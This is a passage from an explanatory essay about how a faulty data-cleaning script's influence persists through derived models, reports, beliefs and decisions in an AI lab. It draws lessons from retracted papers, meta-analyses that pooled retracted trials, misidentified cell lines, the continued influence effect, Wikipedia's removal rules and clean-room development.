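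It is less clear how far down the chain such definitions reach. If the FTC ordered a lab to delete every model developed using D1, the order would plainly cover M1. M2 was trained only on text that M1 generated, not on D1 itself, so a lawyer could argue either way. The wording of the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook data, fits M2 better because it covered work product that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data. A regulator that wants to reach models like M2 could avoid the argument by explicitly including models trained on another model's output.

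The FTC checked compliance mainly through paperwork. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and the FTC could ask for further reports and records. The order did not require an outside expert to test the company's remaining models. Such a test would have had limited value, because the available methods can suggest that one model descends from another but can't rule it out. The sworn statement depends on the company's own records of which photos went into which model, and a company that never kept those records can't know whether its statement is true.

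## What stays in people's beliefs and in the published record

Suppose the lab in the example has withdrawn every suspect file and retrained both models. Its researchers have still read the report, P, and remember the result R1. Suppose also that P claims models learn more from long answers than from short ones. R1 seemed to support this claim, but the faulty script, S1, had deleted short answers from the data behind it. Like an agent with a bad note in its memory, a colleague who believed P might set a minimum answer length in a new script, and the lineage graph would not link that script to S1.

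Published science offers the best measurements of how long such influence lasts, because journals retract papers publicly and other papers list what they cite.

### Citations after a retraction

A retraction reduces the use of a paper but often doesn't end it. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers before retraction and 0.47 times as many two years after it, a relative drop of nearly two thirds. They still received about two citations each that year.

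Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 papers at random from about 53,000 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. A citation index held 397 of them, and 212 of those (53%) had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. These 2,210 later citations were spread unevenly, with a median of one per paper and 637 for a single paper.

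Few authors cite a retracted paper to warn readers about it. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in open-access biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Publicity seems to make acknowledgment more common. They cite a study of Andrew Wakefield's notorious paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which the *Lancet* fully retracted in 2010. From 2005 to 2010, 38% of citations acknowledged the partial or full retraction, and from 2011 to 2018, 72% did. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) also found that highly cited papers lose a larger share of their citations after retraction than obscure ones. A minor internal result like R1 is more like the obscure papers, although a lab can at least tell all its staff about a retraction.

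Reference lists don't show all of a retracted paper's influence. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case in which researchers followed one retracted paper through two generations of citations. Of 161 papers in the second generation, 23 relied on the retracted paper's information without citing it.

Citing retracted work is also weak evidence that a paper is bad. Mohasel Arjomandi followed 10.5 million biomedical papers from February 2024 to October 2026. Journals retracted 0.31% of those that cited a retracted paper and 0.035% of those that didn't. Papers that cited retracted work were thus almost nine times as likely to be retracted, or about three times as likely when compared with papers from the same journal and year. But 84% of the papers retracted in that period cited no retracted work.

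AI systems learn from the same literature. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A separate test used corrected errors in European Union law. When five models saw the original and corrected wording side by side without labels, they picked the corrected version 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. When each version had a date and a label, the four larger models picked the corrected one at least 99% of the time. The labels made the test easy, but the result suggests that a lab should put a withdrawal notice inside the old report, where an agent will read it, and not only in a separate list.

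### Reviews that included retracted trials

Retracted work does more direct harm when somebody uses its numbers. In medicine, this happens in meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials into one estimate. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) started from 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 reviews that had pooled data from them. They then reran 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials.

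| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The estimated effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

About four in five of the rerun meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance status. Usually only one of the pooled trials had been retracted, and larger meta-analyses were less likely to change. But in 5% of the meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues tried to rerun, journals had retracted every trial, leaving no evidence. A 2006 review of anti-nausea drugs lost 16 of its 19 trials comparing droperidol with granisetron. The 19 trials had shown a 36% difference in risk, but the remaining three showed no clear difference.

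Xu and colleagues also found 157 guideline documents that drew on the 68 most seriously affected reviews. These guidelines did not necessarily give bad advice. One on nausea after surgery, for example, cited the 2006 review but did not use that comparison.

Repairing a meta-analysis takes little work compared with retraining a model, because most reviews print each trial's numbers. Yet only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction, according to a figure cited in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. Many reviewers also overlook retractions that have already happened. Of the 847 reviews, 38% came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials.

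Telling people directly that they have relied on retracted work doesn't help much. In 2020, researchers emailed the people who had written 86 reviews and guidelines that relied on 27 retracted osteoporosis trials. They randomly chose whether to contact one author or up to three, and whether to copy in the journal's editor. Half of the emails got a reply, and copying in the editor made no difference to the number of replies. Some authors replied that their paper was too old to bother with, or that they couldn't afford to redo the analysis. A year later, only nine of the 86 publications had a published notice, letter or retraction. The researchers had judged that the findings of 44 would probably change if the retracted trials were removed, and nobody had taken any action on 39 of those.

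A recall notice inside a lab could fail in the same way. It would probably work better if the lab assigned one person to recheck each descendant artifact, gave that person time to do it, and kept the artifact out of trusted use until the recheck was done.

### Misidentified cell lines

A cell line is a stock of cells that biologists keep growing and share between laboratories. Sometimes cells from another line contaminate the stock and take over, so a paper about lung cancer may actually describe liver cells. The most common contaminant is HeLa, a line from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* reports that Stanley Gartler showed in 1967 that HeLa had replaced 18 other lines, and that he was met with disbelief and resentment.

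A bad cell line resembles S1 because it is a shared tool whose fault affects everyone who uses it. In *The ghosts of HeLa*, Horbach and Halffman (2017) searched for papers that had used any of 451 misidentified lines with no known authentic stock. They found 32,755 articles, up to a tenth of which may be false hits, and estimated that other papers had cited these more than 500,000 times. The article count is more informative than the citation count, which shows how far the influence could have spread but not how many papers are wrong, since a citing paper may mention the work only in passing.

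Horbach and Halffman examined ALVA-31, a cell line that biologists established in 1993 from what they took to be a new human prostate cancer. In 2001 others showed it was identical to an existing prostate line, PC-3. Of the 56 articles that referred to ALVA-31, 22 came out after this discovery. Researchers had used the cells in 20 of the 22, the latest in 2016, and only two of the articles mentioned the misidentification.

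In one of these studies, researchers repeated their ALVA-31 work on other prostate cell lines to check that the result didn't depend on one type of cell. One of those lines was PC-3, which they didn't know was the same line as ALVA-31.

Public warnings have not stopped researchers from using misidentified cell lines. Weiskirchen (2026), in *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register*, reports that the international register now lists 608 lines, 560 of them with no known authentic stock. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* describes a search for papers that used eight lines contaminated with HeLa cells. The number of these papers, and of citations to them, kept rising after the contamination was announced.

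Checking at submission catches more. *Cell line authentication* describes three years in which editors demanded proof of identity for the human cell lines in 747 manuscripts. In effect, they quarantined each paper until its authors had done the check. They sent back about 65% of the submissions because valid documents were missing, and found that 216 of 4,138 cell lines (5.2%) were misidentified.

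### Beliefs that survive a correction

Many of the authors who cite retracted papers probably don't know about the retraction. But even when people know that a statement has been corrected, it often continues to shape their reasoning. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which participants read an invented news report about a waterworks that shuts down because of dead fish. The report first blames a company for dumping chemicals and later withdraws the accusation. Many participants still agree that the company should take responsibility.

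*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports that the effect can appear even when participants remember the correction or the experimenters warned them beforehand that misinformation tends to persist.

Estimates of its size differ greatly. A 2017 meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues found that the influence remaining after a correction was large, at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. A 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky found a correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to about 0.1 standard deviations. In the 2020 analysis, corrections worked less well when the false statement came from a credible source, when people had seen it repeatedly, and when the correction came late. All three conditions could easily apply to R1, which came from the lab's own team, appeared again in P, and went uncorrected until somebody found the fault in S1.

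The effect doesn't always appear. *Did he or didn’t he?* reports three experiments on whether a withdrawn accusation still harmed a person's reputation. One found a small effect and two found none. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found that negative misinformation kept some influence after a correction, but positive misinformation did not.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about researchers. The participants usually read about subjects they knew little about and had no stake in. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* links a stronger response to corrections with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but not with a liking for hard thinking. Researchers might therefore respond more to corrections, and they can also go back to the data. But a researcher who has spent a year on a project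 has a stake in believing its results, which no participant in the waterworks experiment had. It seems safest to assume that experts are affected too, by an unknown amount.

### Wikipedia's presumptive removals

Wikipedia has long had to remove text that editors copied from books and websites. Checking years of edits against every possible source can take far longer than making them did, so the rules for Wikipedia's contributor copyright investigations allow presumptive removal. Once investigators have proved that an editor has a history of extensive copying, they may assume without further evidence that all of the editor's major contributions are copied, and delete them. If this would be controversial or cause a lot of collateral damage, they must first try to find enough volunteers to check the contributions, but may go ahead with wholesale removal if they can't. The Signpost (2010), Wikipedia's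 volunteer newspaper, reported a case in which one editor was blocked indefinitely and more than 10,000 articles were blanked.

This rule is harsher than the blanket reverts in the Linux kernel because it makes a shortage of reviewers a reason for removal. It suits an encyclopedia, where someone can rewrite a lost paragraph and little else breaks in the meantime. The investigators' instructions also prescribe different notices for text removed on presumption and text matched to a source. A lab should keep the same distinction, so that nobody later mistakes an unchecked artifact for a proven failure.

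Wikipedia editors are more cautious about text from AI systems. In August 2025 they let administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual week of discussion. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists the grounds, which include leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and citations to papers that don't exist or are unrelated to the subject. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copy-edit one's own text or to translate. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the aim as protecting a "purely human-written corpus".

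林 (2026) explains in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that a high score from an AI detector is not enough for speedy deletion on Wikipedia. Volunteers open the sources and check whether they support the text. One article about a beetle cited real works in German and French, but the French one was about a different organism. When volunteers find a problem like this, their guide suggests checking the same editor's other recent additions, which resembles a recall that starts from the editor's name.

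LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia has traced more than 30,000 references and footnotes to 2,187 French-language news sites that consist largely of AI-generated text. At an illustrative five minutes per reference, volunteers would need more than 2,500 hours to check them all. Deleting a reference doesn't settle whether the sentence it supported is true.

### Clean-room development

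Deleting a script doesn't stop somebody who remembers it from writing it again. Software companies address this problem with clean-room development. One team studies the original program and writes a specification of what it does, without including any of its code. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the specification. In the 1980s Phoenix Technologies used this method to produce a compatible version of IBM's BIOS, the built-in software that starts a personal computer.

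Clean rooms were meant to avoid infringing copyright, which protects code but not the ideas behind it, so they deliberately allow ideas to be passed on. If the specification for a new S1 includes the faulty rule "drop answers under 20 characters", the second team will reproduce the fault. The lab would do better to specify what the cleaned data is for and have somebody justify each rule again.

Clean rooms also exclude the people who know the most about the problem, and in a small lab nearly everyone may have read P. An AI agent could serve as an inexpensive outsider if its memory holds no notes from the old project and its model was never trained on the suspect code. Like an AI reviewer, it should run on a different model from the agent that wrote S1.

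### Whether ideas need removing at all

One can reply that nobody needs to remove an idea, because even a faulty experiment can suggest something true, and an idea's origin doesn't matter once somebody has tested it against independent evidence. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish how a person arrived at a hypothesis from what justifies it.

For P, this is largely right. Besides relying on R2, the lab could train one model on long answers and another on short ones, using fresh human data and none of the old tools. If the model trained on long answers does better, P's claim has support that is independent of S1. Banning every idea connected to suspect work would also discard true ideas, and nobody could enforce the ban.

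The new evidence must be separate from the old, and people with a stake in the answer may be too quick to say it is. In February 2026 the journal *PLOS One* retracted a paper about a gene and ovarian cancer. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), lists several problems, including that two of the four cell lines were described as ovarian but came from HeLa. The corresponding author replied that this didn't invalidate the findings about how the gene works. That may be so, but HeLa cells can't show how the gene behaves in ovarian cancer, so somebody would have to repeat the experiments on authentic ovarian cancer cells.

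People also have to judge the new test as if they had never seen R1, which is hard if its influence lingers. Suppose that a researcher gave P's claim a 10% chance of being true before R1 and 50% after it. A new test detects a true effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.05, or 16. (R2 is left out here to keep the sum simple.)

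| Belief before the new test | Odds before | Odds after a positive result | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, with R1 set aside | 1 to 9 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 50%, with R1 still counted | 1 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

A researcher who can't stop believing R1 will therefore treat the question as settled when it isn't. The lab could ask someone who hasn't read P to judge the result, which is the clean-room idea applied to evidence instead of code.

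Retesting doesn't help when there is no written claim to retest. Suppose that in the week R1 came out, the head of the lab cancelled a project on teaching models to say "I don't know", because short answers seemed to teach models so little. Three people moved to a new project that collects long essays, and nobody wrote down why. The cancelled project left no artifacts, so a search from S1 can't find it. People wrote the essays, which are sound and carry no taint, but the lab has them only because of R1. Even if a new test shows that P was wrong, the cancelled project won't restart unless somebody remembers the connection.

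Retractions change what scientists work on. Azoulay and colleagues (2015), cited by Mohasel Arjomandi, found that after a retraction, related articles lose 5% to 10% of their citations, and fewer new articles and less funding enter the field. Scientists turn away from the discredited line of research, but sound related work suffers too. These figures can't show which projects scientists would have pursued if the retracted paper had never appeared.

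A lab can reduce the problem by treating its larger decisions as artifacts. A two-line note that gives R1 as a reason for cancelling the project would take little time to write, and it would add a link to the lineage graph so that a search from S1 reaches the decision. The search would still miss a researcher who read P, privately concluded that short answers weren't worth studying, and never proposed the project.
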